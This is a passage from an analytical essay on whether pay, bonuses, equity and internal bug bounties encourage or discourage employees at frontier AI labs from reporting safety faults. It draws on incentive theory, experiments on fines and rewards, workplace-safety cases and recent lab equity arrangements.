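The employer can reduce this cost by promising to let some losing projects run. With a cutoff of 30%, the average payout in the example falls to about $52,000. A project just short of breaking even loses little if it continues, and continuing it preserves the engineer's reason to work hard. But the promise is hard to keep, because once the employer hears the warning, it does better by cancelling. If it can't resist cancelling, warnings can become so expensive that the employer is better off not asking for them. Levitt and Snyder note that the employer could instead let the engineer decide whether to cancel. With the right bonuses, she would stop exactly the projects below the cutoff.

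A frontier lab should not treat dangerous models the way the theory advises employers to treat loss-making projects. In the theory, the employer bears the loss from a project it lets continue, but if a released model helps criminals break into a hospital's network, patients bear much of the harm.

A result more useful to labs is that honest warnings add nothing to the wage bill when the employer can act on them and still see how good the work was. For example, an employer who responds to a warning by buying a backup technology still sees how the original project turns out. Rerunning a faulty safety test is similar, since the new result largely shows whether the warning was right. Holding back a model over a vague fear of misuse is more like cancelling a project, because nobody will learn whether the harm would have happened.

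It also matters who gives the warning. Auditors have little reason to hide faults in work they did not do, and neither would a separate testing team at a lab. But Levitt and Snyder note that an auditor who later realizes he missed a fraud has as much reason to hide his error as anyone else. Close monitoring can replace some of the payments for bad news, though bank tellers are easier to monitor than researchers. The support for all this is mostly logic and anecdote, since Levitt and Snyder had no systematic data to test their predictions.

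### Work that nobody measures

In practice, the engineer has more than the one task assumed so far. She builds things that her manager can count, and she looks for faults, which is much harder to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that tying pay strongly to measured work draws effort away from work that is hard to measure.

Their main example was the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected such teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, and expected some to cheat. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her geography students the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

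If the employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

a = V₁ − dV₂.

V₁ is the value to the employer of another hour on the measured task, V₂ is the value of another hour on the unmeasured task, and d is the number of hours of unmeasured work that each extra hour of measured work displaces. Suppose an hour spent on a launch is worth $300 to a lab, an hour of fault-finding is worth $400, and each extra launch hour displaces half an hour of fault-finding. The lab should then pay $100 for the launch hour. If each launch hour displaces a full hour of fault-finding, the formula gives minus $100, and the lab does better to pay no launch bonus.

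This can make a flat salary the best contract even when the employer can measure part of the job perfectly and the employee responds strongly to bonuses. The argument depends on people doing some of the unmeasured work without extra pay, because they enjoy it or think it matters. If the engineer would never look for faults unprompted, a flat salary would not make her start. The conflict between tasks disappears when they help each other. For example, an engineer who automates a safety check may also speed up the launch, so a launch bonus could lead to more checking.

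An employer can encourage unmeasured work either by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it. Taking launches out of the bonus formula for a lab's safety testers might therefore do as much as adding a prize for finding faults. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, with strong incentives only in the first. A lab could do this by keeping its testers on salary and giving launch bonuses only to its product engineers. The disadvantage is that the product engineers, who know the code best, would have even less reason to mention its faults.

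A reward for reporting can cause the same trouble, because reports are easier to count than prevention. An engineer who earns money for each report has a reason to file trivial ones and to let preventable faults happen. At worst, she could create a fault herself. Levitt and Snyder's ranking of payments partly guards against this because it always pays less for bad news than for good work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for their theory in the way companies pay. Fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants in the same chains typically get no bonus for sales or profit. According to the theory, this is because managers with a sales bonus might neglect the long-term value of a restaurant they don't own. Other explanations are possible, and bonuses for low accident rates offer a more direct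 test.

### Does payment displace a sense of duty?

Many engineers would report a faulty test because they think they ought to. We can add this to the inequality as D, the dollar value an employee puts on doing the right thing:

R + D + pF > c + L.

Suppose D is $3,000 for the engineer who sees a 1% chance of losing her equity. Without a reward, her reasons to report are worth $8,000 and her reasons not to are worth $6,000, so she reports. If the lab then introduces a $500 reward, she begins to think of reporting as a badly paid chore, and D falls to zero. Her reasons to report are now worth only $5,500, so she stays quiet. She would have reported if the lab had offered $2,000 or no reward.

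The best-known evidence for such an effect comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which recorded how often parents arrived late to collect their children from ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centers began to fine parents 10 shekels, about $2.70, for arriving at least ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those six rose from an average of 8 a week per center to about 16. They did not fall back after the centers dropped the fine in week 17, and averaged almost 19 over the last four weeks. At the four centers without a fine, late arrivals fell from 10 to about 8.

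Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on what the day-care fine taught parents than on the common explanation, that it turned a duty into a service parents could buy. Before the fine, nobody had told parents what would happen if they were late collecting their children too often, and they may have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. Once the fine was introduced, they could infer that 10 shekels was the worst they would face. A small published penalty for hiding a safety problem could likewise lead employees to think they risk little by hiding one.

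Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *Pay Enough*, tested the effect of small payments. They paid 160 students 60 shekels each to attend a session and answer 50 quiz questions. Students who got nothing extra answered 28.4 correctly on average. Those who earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer averaged 23.1, while those who earned one or three shekels averaged about 34. In a second experiment, pairs of high-school students collected for charity from door to door. Unpaid pairs raised 239 shekels on average, pairs paid 1% of what they collected raised 154, and pairs paid 10% raised 219.

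The harm from small payments is less certain than these averages suggest. In each experiment, if a small payment made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Much of the gap came from people who made almost no effort. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) describe one possible explanation, that students with no bonus assumed their attendance fee already covered the work and so did it as agreed. If so, an engineer who regards reporting as part of her salaried job may do it more willingly than one offered $50 for it.

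Managers may not expect a small payment to lower performance. The researchers offered 53 other students one shekel for every question a quiz-taker got right, and let them choose whether to give the quiz-taker a tenth of it. Forty-six chose to pay, although quiz-takers who received a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those who received nothing.

Fining parents for late pickups had the opposite result in a French town. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, report that late pickups in Asnières-sur-Seine fell from about 159 a month to 96 in the year after the town introduced a fine. The town had consulted parents on the design, explained how lateness burdened staff, and based the fine on the length of the delay and the family's income. The town could also exclude a child as a last resort. We can't tell which of these features mattered, but a fine evidently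 doesn't have to weaken people's sense of duty.

Studies of reporting itself also disagree. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017), a laboratory experiment, found that money made people considerably more willing to report law-breaking and did not substantially displace their other motives. But *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (Fiorin), a field experiment, found that the effect depends on whether colleagues could be penalized. It asked 2,040 employees of Afghanistan's education ministry to report confidentially on colleagues' attendance. Some could earn money for reporting an absence. Some also heard examples of the penalties that absent colleagues might face, while others thought the reports were only for research. When reports could lead to penalties, 15% of unpaid employees reported a colleague, and offering money cut reporting by 32%. When employees thought the reports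 were only for research, money increased reporting.

This is closer to a frontier lab's problem than the example of late parents, although absence from work, unlike a broken set-up file, is usually deliberate. It suggests that a lab should ensure reports don't harm honest colleagues before it pays for them. An engineer may happily accept $1,000 for finding a bug in a shared file, but feel ashamed to take it if the file's author loses a bonus as a result.

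Paying only for serious problems can also discourage people from reporting smaller ones. ASIS International's *whistleblowing money v. motivation* (2018) describes an experiment by Berger, Perreault and Wainberg with 166 graduate accounting students. It tested schemes like the US Securities and Exchange Commission's, which pays whistleblowers only if their information leads to a recovery of at least $1 million. According to Florida Atlantic University's summary, a minimum like this can make some frauds less likely to come to light than if there were no rewards. Once people think of reporting as paid work, they have less reason to do it unpaid. A near miss at a lab could easily fall below such a threshold.

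### What the models leave out

The inequality treats a 5% chance of losing $400,000 as the same as a $20,000 bill. Most people would pay more than $20,000 to avoid that risk, especially if the shares are most of their wealth, so the reward needed is probably higher than the table shows. The engineer also has to guess the probabilities, and the lab has to offset the risk she thinks she faces, even if her true chance of dismissal is close to zero.

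If her manager decides whether a report deserves a reward, the yes-man problem returns as well.

The inequality also leaves out futility. An engineer with nothing to fear can still stay quiet if she thinks a report won't change anything. In the laboratory experiments of *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), almost nobody used a reporting system when punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, and misconduct was more common than with no system. When punishment was severe and certain, people did report, and the system could deter misconduct. At an AI lab, staff would more often see a report lead to a repair than to a punishment.

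Finally, the engineer in the models can only report to her employer or keep quiet. In reality she may also be able to go to a regulator, which may pay far more. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018) summarizes a model of employees who discover a crime at work. If they report it internally, they may stop the crime and be spared the distress of seeing it happen, but they give up the outside reward. Once that reward is large enough, most employees in the model no longer tell their employer first.

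## Does tying pay to safety bring problems out or hide them?

Employers link pay to safety in three main ways. An outcome-based bonus rises when recorded accidents or incidents fall. Activity pay rewards safety work, such as completing an audit or fixing a hazard. Equity links pay to safety only as far as safety affects the share price.

Each would influence the engineer with the faulty test differently. If her department earns a bonus for every quarter without an incident, her report may cost her colleagues money. If the lab pays her for checking logs, she loses nothing when she finds a fault. If most of her wealth is in the lab's shares, she may wonder how a three-day delay or a disaster would affect their price.

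### Bonuses for low injury rates

BP's refinery in Texas City tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness. In March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 workers and injured 180 others, and an independent panel later found that workers had feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a US Government Accountability Office review for Congress, begins with this case. The case doesn't establish that the bonuses kept anyone from reporting problems, since workers can fear reprisals even without a bonus.

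An outcome-based bonus can reward underreporting because the employer sees only the injuries that staff report. Suppose a factory has 20 injuries in a year and workers report 15 of them, a capture rate of 75%. The company introduces a bonus, and the next year workers report nine. The factory may have become safer and had only 12 injuries, with the same capture rate, or it may have had 20 again, with the capture rate down to 45%. The company pays the same bonus in both cases, and workers can hide a sprained wrist more easily than they can prevent one.

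GAO interviewed more than 50 experts and industry officials, and several said that these bonuses may lead workers to hide injuries, especially when the injury is minor or easy to conceal and the reward is large. Group rewards add pressure from colleagues. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which each group of drivers started with 200 Swedish kronor per vehicle, or 6,000 for a group with 30 cars. Each accident that a driver caused cost the group 100 or 200 kronor, and after a year the drivers could spend the rest on a party or a trip. In a group with 30 cars, one accident cost at most a thirtieth of the money, so a driver probably worried more about annoying colleagues than about the cash. An engineer can hide a misconfigured test just by saying nothing, which is easier than hiding a dented van.

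The research is weaker than the experts' warnings might suggest. GAO found six US studies from 2001 to 2011 that evaluated safety incentives. Only two looked at reporting, and neither found an effect. Only one of those two dealt with outcome-based bonuses, and it asked nurses in two states how often people at their workplaces reported injuries, which they may have misremembered or never known. Three of the other studies found that incentives reduced injury rates, but under-reporting would also reduce the recorded rate.

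Researchers have trouble doing better because they can rarely see workers' medical records. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) got around this in the construction industry by comparing 38 contractors' official injury logs with medical claims to a shared insurance program. Contractors with a poor safety climate had left 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% at contractors with a good one. Workers had not kept these injuries entirely secret, since the insurer knew about them, but someone at the company had failed to log them. A bonus for low injury rates can therefore make the log inaccurate even if every worker is honest, because the supervisor who keeps it may earn the bonus too.

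Workers also under-report injuries where no bonus is offered, so a bonus for low numbers adds to a problem that most employers already have. In 2016, the on-site clinic at a Korean semiconductor company was managing 445 employees with lasting pain, far fewer than a staff survey suggested. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, which describes the survey, recommends investigating departments with unusually few cases as well as those with unusually many. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a systematic review, notes that many workers have difficulty reporting injuries even though US law protects their right to do so.

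The closest evidence concerns drug tests rather than pay. GAO cites a study of a large retail chain which found signs that testing staff after accidents discouraged them from reporting minor injuries that were easy to hide. Losing a bonus is less intrusive than a drug test, but it also makes reporting unpleasant, so it may well have a similar effect.

These bonuses were common despite the doubts. GAO estimated that 22% of US manufacturers had them in 2010, including 45% of those with at least 250 workers. Among contractors whose customers asked for injury figures before signing a contract, 38% had them, compared with 13% of other contractors. So pressure to keep injury counts low can come from outside the company. If customers or regulators start comparing frontier labs by the number of incidents they disclose, labs will have a similar reason to want few reports.

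### How the US regulator changed its position

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplace safety in the United States. In 2012 Richard Fairfax, a senior OSHA official, wrote a memo that treated safety bonuses as potentially retaliatory, according to *OSHA clarifies stance on anti-retaliation measures to the relief of employers*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. In May 2016 OSHA published a rule that banned retaliation against employees for reporting work injuries. The rule did not mention bonuses, but OSHA explained that it could apply to them, because workers might hide injuries to keep an award. Employers objected. *OSHA softens approach to safety incentive programs and post-incident drug testing*, by the law firm Constangy, notes that OSHA had enforced the provision very little by the time it softened its position.

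OSHA (2018) made that change in an October memo telling its regional offices that the rule does not prohibit outcome-based bonuses. An employer may withhold a bonus because somebody reported an injury, as long as it has taken adequate precautions to ensure that employees feel free to report. A promise not to retaliate may not be enough, especially if employees who report would lose a substantial reward. OSHA suggested adding rewards for identifying unsafe conditions, training staff in their right to report, and measuring how willing they are to report. Rewards for reporting hazards and near misses are always allowed.

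Critics thought the memo gave employers too much freedom. ISHN's *OSHA weakens workers protections against retaliation for reporting injuries*, a commentary in a safety trade magazine, called the memo a return to blaming the worker. OSHA cited no new research for the change. A compliance service still carried the memo in May 2026. Orr & Reno's *OSHA regulatory agenda 2026* lists new procedures for handling retaliation complaints among OSHA's plans for that year, but these don't address how employers design bonuses.

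The rule covers injuries and illnesses at work, so it would not protect an engineer who reports a flaw in a model. But a lab could still follow OSHA's suggestion to measure how willing staff are to report problems. Without such a measure, a lab that pays for low incident numbers cannot tell whether incidents are rare or staff are not reporting them.

### Transocean's best year

In April 2010 an explosion on Transocean's drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees, and started an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico that lasted for months. The following spring Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been its "best year in safety performance", as Gilbert and Tracy reported in *“2010 Safest Year In Company History” Says Transocean* (2011), and it paid its executives safety bonuses for the year.

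Transocean based the claim on two statistics, its total recordable incident rate and its total potential severity rate, according to Contrary Magazine's *Transocean Execs Get Bonuses after 'Best Year in Safety,' Despite Gulf Oil*. Companies usually calculate the incident rate as

recorded injuries × 200,000 / hours worked,

where 200,000 hours is roughly a year's work for 100 people. In an invented example, a company has 18,000 full-time workers, who put in 36 million hours a year. If it records 135 injuries, its rate is 0.75. If nine more workers die, the rate rises to 0.80. Nine cut fingers that needed stitches would raise it by the same amount, and ten fewer sprains would more than cancel the rise.

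Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, complained that the statistics ignored the 11 deaths. The example suggests that an incident rate might barely have moved even if it had included the deaths. Dittrick's *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* reported that, after the press coverage, the executives said they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. SkyTruth's *Transocean Donates Bonuses to Victim’s Families* (2011) put the donation at $250,000 and said the safety bonuses were a quarter of all the bonuses the executives received that year.

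This can happen even if nobody hides anything. Transocean's crews may have reported every sprain, and there may really have been fewer of them. But the number of small accidents is a poor measure of the risk of a huge one, which has different causes. A frontier lab that paid executives bonuses for a low number of security incidents could likewise pay them in full in the year of its worst break-in.

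The number of incidents a lab records also depends on how hard it looks for them. If executives' bonuses fell with each recorded incident, installing a monitor that caught more incidents would reduce their pay.

### Paying for safety work

Paying workers for safety activities avoids this particular conflict. GAO gives the example of an employer that hands out gift cards to workers who identify hazards and suggest improvements. About 14% of US manufacturers rewarded safe behavior in 2010, fewer than rewarded low injury rates. The evidence for rewarding behavior is limited but slightly more favorable than the evidence for rewarding low rates. One study in GAO's review found that rewards for safe behavior were associated with lower injury rates, while rewards for low rates had no effect. However, another found that rewards for behavior did not affect reporting.

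*Evaluating the effects of safety incentives on worker safety behavior control* used images of workers to judge whether they were behaving safely, so its measure did not depend on what they chose to report. Most of the earlier research it summarizes found that money affects safe behavior more than other rewards do, although the effect fades over time. Checking a model evaluation is harder to photograph than safe behavior, but a lab can do something similar by paying engineers to review the logs of randomly chosen past tests.

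People can earn activity pay while doing the activity badly. An engineer who has to complete five audits by Friday may skim the logs and find nothing. If the lab instead pays her for each hazard fixed, she may pick the easy ones and leave the fault that would take a month, as the model of employees with several tasks predicts. Some hospitals have paid doctors for filing incident reports, which are easy to count but may not be useful. A lab could check its audits by having another engineer repeat a few of them, or by planting known faults to see whether the auditors find them.

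### Executive pay at Microsoft and Boeing

Two large US companies gave safety more weight in executive pay in 2024, both after an embarrassing failure. Microsoft did so after the e-mail breach that had led it to add security to every employee's review. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that, from July, a third of the individual-performance part of each senior executive's annual bonus would depend on security.

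This is a smaller share of pay than it sounds. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, received $79.1 million for the year to June 2024, mostly in stock. His cash bonus would have been about $10.7 million, but he asked the board to reduce it because of the security failures, and he received $5.2 million. The full bonus would have been about an eighth of his total pay, so a third of one part of it is less than 5% of the total. His total pay still rose by 63% that year and reached $96.5 million the year after.

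Boeing went further after a panel blew out of one of its 737 MAX 9 aircraft in flight in January 2024. Until then, financial results had determined 75% of annual bonuses in its commercial aircraft division, and operational measures, including quality and safety, had determined the other 25%. In March, Boeing announced that safety and quality would determine 60% of that division's bonuses. In its other divisions, financial results would still determine 75%, but safety and quality would make up all of the remaining 25%. These percentages apply to annual bonuses, but Boeing's executives, like Microsoft's, receive much of their pay in stock.

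In April 2024 Boeing said that employee reports had increased by more than 500% since January, compared with 2023. But it had announced the new bonus formula only in March. Before then, the accident, the news coverage and the government investigations had given employees reasons to come forward and managers reasons to listen. The figure therefore doesn't show whether, or how much, the bonuses contributed.

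It also matters how the company measures quality. If a bonus depends on reducing the hours that mechanics spend redoing faulty work, a mechanic who reports a badly drilled hole adds to those hours. That is an outcome-based bonus, with all the problems of the injury schemes. A bonus based on how quickly the company fixes the faults that staff report avoids this conflict, because the measure needs those reports. A headline figure such as 60% does not show which measure the company uses.

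Nadella's reduced bonus suggests a partial remedy for what happened at Transocean, where the executives collected safety bonuses because the statistics looked good. If a company's board can overrule the bonus formula after a disaster, it does not have to reward executives for misleading statistics. But it can only respond to failures it knows about, and Nadella's pay fell after a government review board had published its criticism of Microsoft. An executive who expects the company's board to react only to public failures still has a reason to want problems to stay private.

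### How shares change what an employee stands to lose

At frontier labs, bonuses matter less than shares. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion in equity, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). The average was about $44 million each, though recent recruits presumably have far less than early ones. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day and closer to $1 trillion by 28 November, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). A fall to $1 trillion would reduce a holding worth $2 million at the end of that first day to about $1.1 million. No lab is likely to offer a reward for reporting problems that comes close to a loss of that size.

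Suppose an engineer owns $2 million in shares and is deciding whether to report a fault. If her report delays a launch and the share price drops by 0.5%, she loses $10,000. If she keeps quiet, there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would cut the share price by 40%, an expected loss of $8,000. As a shareholder, she does slightly better by saying nothing. If the chance of disaster is 2%, the expected loss is $16,000 and she does better by reporting the fault. Nobody knows these probabilities well, so an engineer who would rather not cause trouble can easily persuade herself that the risk is small.

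But if news of the fault gets out and the share price falls by 5%, she loses $100,000, and so does every colleague with a similar holding. Her shares therefore give her a much stronger reason to avoid publicity than to avoid a short delay. This could make her more willing to report a problem inside the company, where people can fix it quietly, and less willing to go to a regulator or a journalist if they don't fix it.

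Some evidence suggests that stock options discourage whistleblowing. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined US companies that had misstated their accounts. These companies gave ordinary employees more stock options while they were misreporting, and those that gave more were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegations. This is a correlation, and it concerns false accounts, which almost always hurt the share price when exposed. A safety problem that the company can fix before launch may not hurt the share price.

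### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested equity, which employees normally keep when they leave, if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the practice in Vox that month.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. He believed he was giving up equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After the story appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained the terms. Some of these documents had Altman's signature.

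OpenAI backed down within days. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promise not to criticize the company, except where the promise was mutual. Kokotajlo did not have to give up the money he had been willing to lose.

If Altman's account is right, OpenAI never carried out the threat, but employees deciding whether to sign still had to consider that it could. The secrecy made this worse, because people who had signed could not warn those who had not yet faced the decision. The agreements mainly restricted criticism after an employee had left. But an engineer thinking of challenging her department head might also consider that the dispute could end with her leaving, which the terms made much more expensive. OpenAI's reversal protected only vested equity.

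### Leaving before the shares vest

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. Employees' equity began to vest only after six months, so he left without any shares, Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That makes it harder to dismiss his warnings as marketing, a common accusation against AI researchers who describe their own products as dangerous.

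Coxon's case shows that unvested equity does not silence everyone, but we can't tell from one resignation how many people it does silence. We don't hear about an employee who decides to wait two more months and then forgets the matter. Coxon also still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he gave up less of his wealth than a colleague whose only shares were in Anthropic would have. And he was warning of a future risk rather than reporting an existing fault. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners.

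### What Anthropic's listing changed

Employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges it. A listed company's shares have a public price, and employees can sell them once any lock-up (a waiting period) has ended. Before its listing, Anthropic was planning to let some existing shareholders sell immediately and considering longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*.

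Selling shares may make some employees braver. An engineer who has sold $5 million in shares can afford to lose her job, and her manager knows it. But the money may also lead employees to leave. Palazzolo raised that question on the day of the listing in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, and Fore reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worried about keeping employees who are committed to its mission. If the safety staff who can afford to speak up retire instead, the lab could end up relying on newcomers, who have the most unvested equity to lose.

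Anthropic had to disclose its executives' pay when it filed to go public. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, earned $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock, according to *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that he and his sister Daniela, the company's president, now each receive a salary of $1.4 million and were each granted about 2.9 million stock units in 2026. These turn into shares in quarterly installments over several years if the executive stays. An award with only that condition pays the same whether safety work is good or bad, unless that work affects the share price. Companies can attach other conditions, as SpaceX does with Elon Musk's awards, which depend on targets such as the company's market value and a colony on Mars.

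Anthropic has unusual protection from impatient shareholders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters. Employees receive a separate class of share that lets them vote on a few matters and has no financial value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. So outside investors cannot easily force a hasty launch, but the founders and employees also own a great deal of stock.

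Anthropic also acknowledges some disagreement among its staff. It tells investors that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity and that this concern exists "within our organization", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). An engineer at Anthropic can hardly be called disloyal for a worry that her employer has put in a legal document. But that worry is about the technology in general, so it helps her less when she wants to say that a specific test run by a colleague is wrong.

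### Don't shareholders lose from a disaster too?

The main argument for paying staff in shares is that a disaster would hurt them financially too. Employees whose savings depend on the company ought to want its models tested properly, and a founder with billions at stake should want this most of all. Anthropic's conduct gives the argument some support. Amodei has listed steps that he says were very costly to the company, such as strong safeguards against biological weapons and the delay of its Mythos model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to act. A safety step can also raise the share price in the long run, in which case owning shares gives staff a reason to support it, as the argument claims.

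Holding shares is a weaker incentive to prevent the worst disasters, because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion and a model has a 0.5% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $25 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $5 billion, even if the disaster would make their shares worthless. If a delay that removed the risk would cost the company $10 billion, shareholders would do better to launch, even though waiting would be better for everyone else.

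Insurance premiums might make the company pay for more of that risk in advance. But Nolan reports that Anthropic warns investors that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. People who had no say in the launch would bear the rest of the loss. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about these people.

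The argument is weaker still if staff can sell shares before a fault comes to light. A flaw in a model may take years to cause harm, while an employee's next shares may vest in three months. The engineer with $2 million in shares had an expected loss of $16,000 from a 2% chance of disaster, which outweighed the $10,000 cost of a delay. If she expects to sell half her shares before anyone could discover the fault, her expected loss falls to $8,000, and she does better by keeping quiet.

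Longer lock-ups would help with this, because the engineer would still own the shares when the harm appeared. Longer vesting would too, but it would also give her more to lose if she were dismissed for speaking up. A lab could avoid that problem by letting shares vest quickly and then making employees wait several years to sell them, whether or not they still worked there. She would still lose money if the model caused a disaster, but her manager could not take the shares away by dismissing her.

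## Do internal bug bounties work?

Unlike a bonus for having few accidents, a bug bounty pays people to report flaws. Software companies mostly offer bounties to outsiders, but some run internal bug bounties for their own staff.

### How a bounty runs

The company first sets the scope (the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for) and publishes a table of maximum rewards. A hunter who finds a flaw within the scope sends in a report explaining how to reproduce it. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google handles these reports. Security engineers check the report, then grade how sensitive the affected system is and how severe an attack could be. They set the payment, adding money for a good report and reducing the amount if the flaw would be hard to exploit. The team that owns the product then has to fix the flaw.

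Repairs can take months, so people who report bugs need some response in the meantime. The software company GitLab has a guide, *HackerOne Process*, for the staff who run its bug bounty. It allows them to make a partial payment as soon as someone has assessed the report. They may pay an approved reward after 30 days even if nobody has confirmed the fix, and should update the reporter at least once a month. These rules would suit an internal scheme too.

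Checking reports takes a lot of skilled time. Most reports to Google don't reveal a product bug, and since 2025 poor reports written with AI have added to reviewers' work. Several people may also report the same flaw. Anthropic pays only for the first report that its staff can reproduce. A lab could apply the same rule to its employees, but it should still thank the second person to report a broken test, who may have lost a day's work because of it.

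### What the money buys

Bounties can be good value. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) covers three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 reports on Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 reports on Firefox. These reports accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. The cost of both programs compared favorably with that of hiring full-time security researchers. An internal scheme may not save as much, because the company already pays the salaries of the staff who look for bugs and loses the other work they would have done.

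Larger rewards seem to bring in better reports. In July 2024 Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the reward for the least sensitive ones unchanged. Over the next six months, reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, and reports of flaws in the most sensitive systems rose by three a month. Wang and colleagues found no significant change in two other Google programs that had kept their old rewards. Something else that happened in July 2024 could explain the increase, but the researchers knew of no large change at competing programs.

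The number of new hunters hardly changed. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because there are two kinds of hunter. Professionals depend on the income and go where the pay is best. Incidental hunters come across a flaw while doing something else, and once the payment covers the trouble of writing it up, more money makes little difference to them. An engineer who finds a faulty safety test while reading logs is more like an incidental hunter. If writing up the flaw and rerunning the test takes $2,000 worth of her time, a reward of about that size may be enough, as long as she isn't afraid for her career.

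### When the hunters are employees

Employees can read source code, logs and internal test results that outsiders never see. They also seem to notice different things. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery* (2023) examined flaws in Firefox and in the software underlying Chrome, and found that those reported by outside bounty hunters differed significantly from those found by internal security teams. So an internal scheme is better as an addition to an outside bounty than as a replacement.

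A scheme also needs many participants. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) found that each hunter's chance of finding another flaw in the same program falls quickly. A lab that invites only its ten safety testers may therefore soon get few new reports, while engineers on other teams could find flaws the testers miss.

Labs already pay employees to prevent faults. If a tester can earn $1,000 by finding a fault on Friday afternoon, she may put less effort into her assigned tests earlier in the week. A lab could exclude faults that people find during assigned work, but then the people who look hardest would earn no bounties. It could also give testers credit for the faults they find in their performance reviews and keep the bounty for everyone else.

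An employee may have created the fault she reports, which is rare for an outsider, so the company must decide whether to pay people for finding their own mistakes.

A few companies have described their internal bug bounties. Dynatrace, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, has completed the "first season" of a bounty for its employees. Pluralsight, an online training company, opened its scheme to all staff, including sales, finance and facilities, because people tended to forget about security after the annual training videos. A practitioner who had run a scheme at a listed software company called the results "quite astounding" in *Here's how running an internal bug bounty program can boost your company's security posture* (Hammond, 2022).

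This evidence is thin. The practitioner worked for a company that sells bounty programs, and Dynatrace and Pluralsight were describing their own schemes. None of these accounts comes from a controlled experiment, so we can't tell how many flaws staff would have reported anyway.

### Paying employees for ideas

A large experiment has tested rewards for employees' suggestions, though not for reports of faults. *A Field Experiment in Motivating Employee Ideas* (Gibbs, Neckermann and Siemroth, 2017) studied HCL Technologies, an Indian company that provides software and other services to large businesses. HCL already had a website where staff could propose improvements. It chose 19 client teams, with more than 11,000 employees in total, and randomly assigned some to a reward scheme for 13 months.

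Employees in the rewarded teams earned nothing for submitting an idea, but if a client accepted it, they earned points they could exchange for consumer goods. These points were worth about 2.2% of a junior employee's monthly take-home pay. If the client gave the idea the top rating after HCL had carried it out, each person who had submitted it earned points worth about another 40% of that pay.

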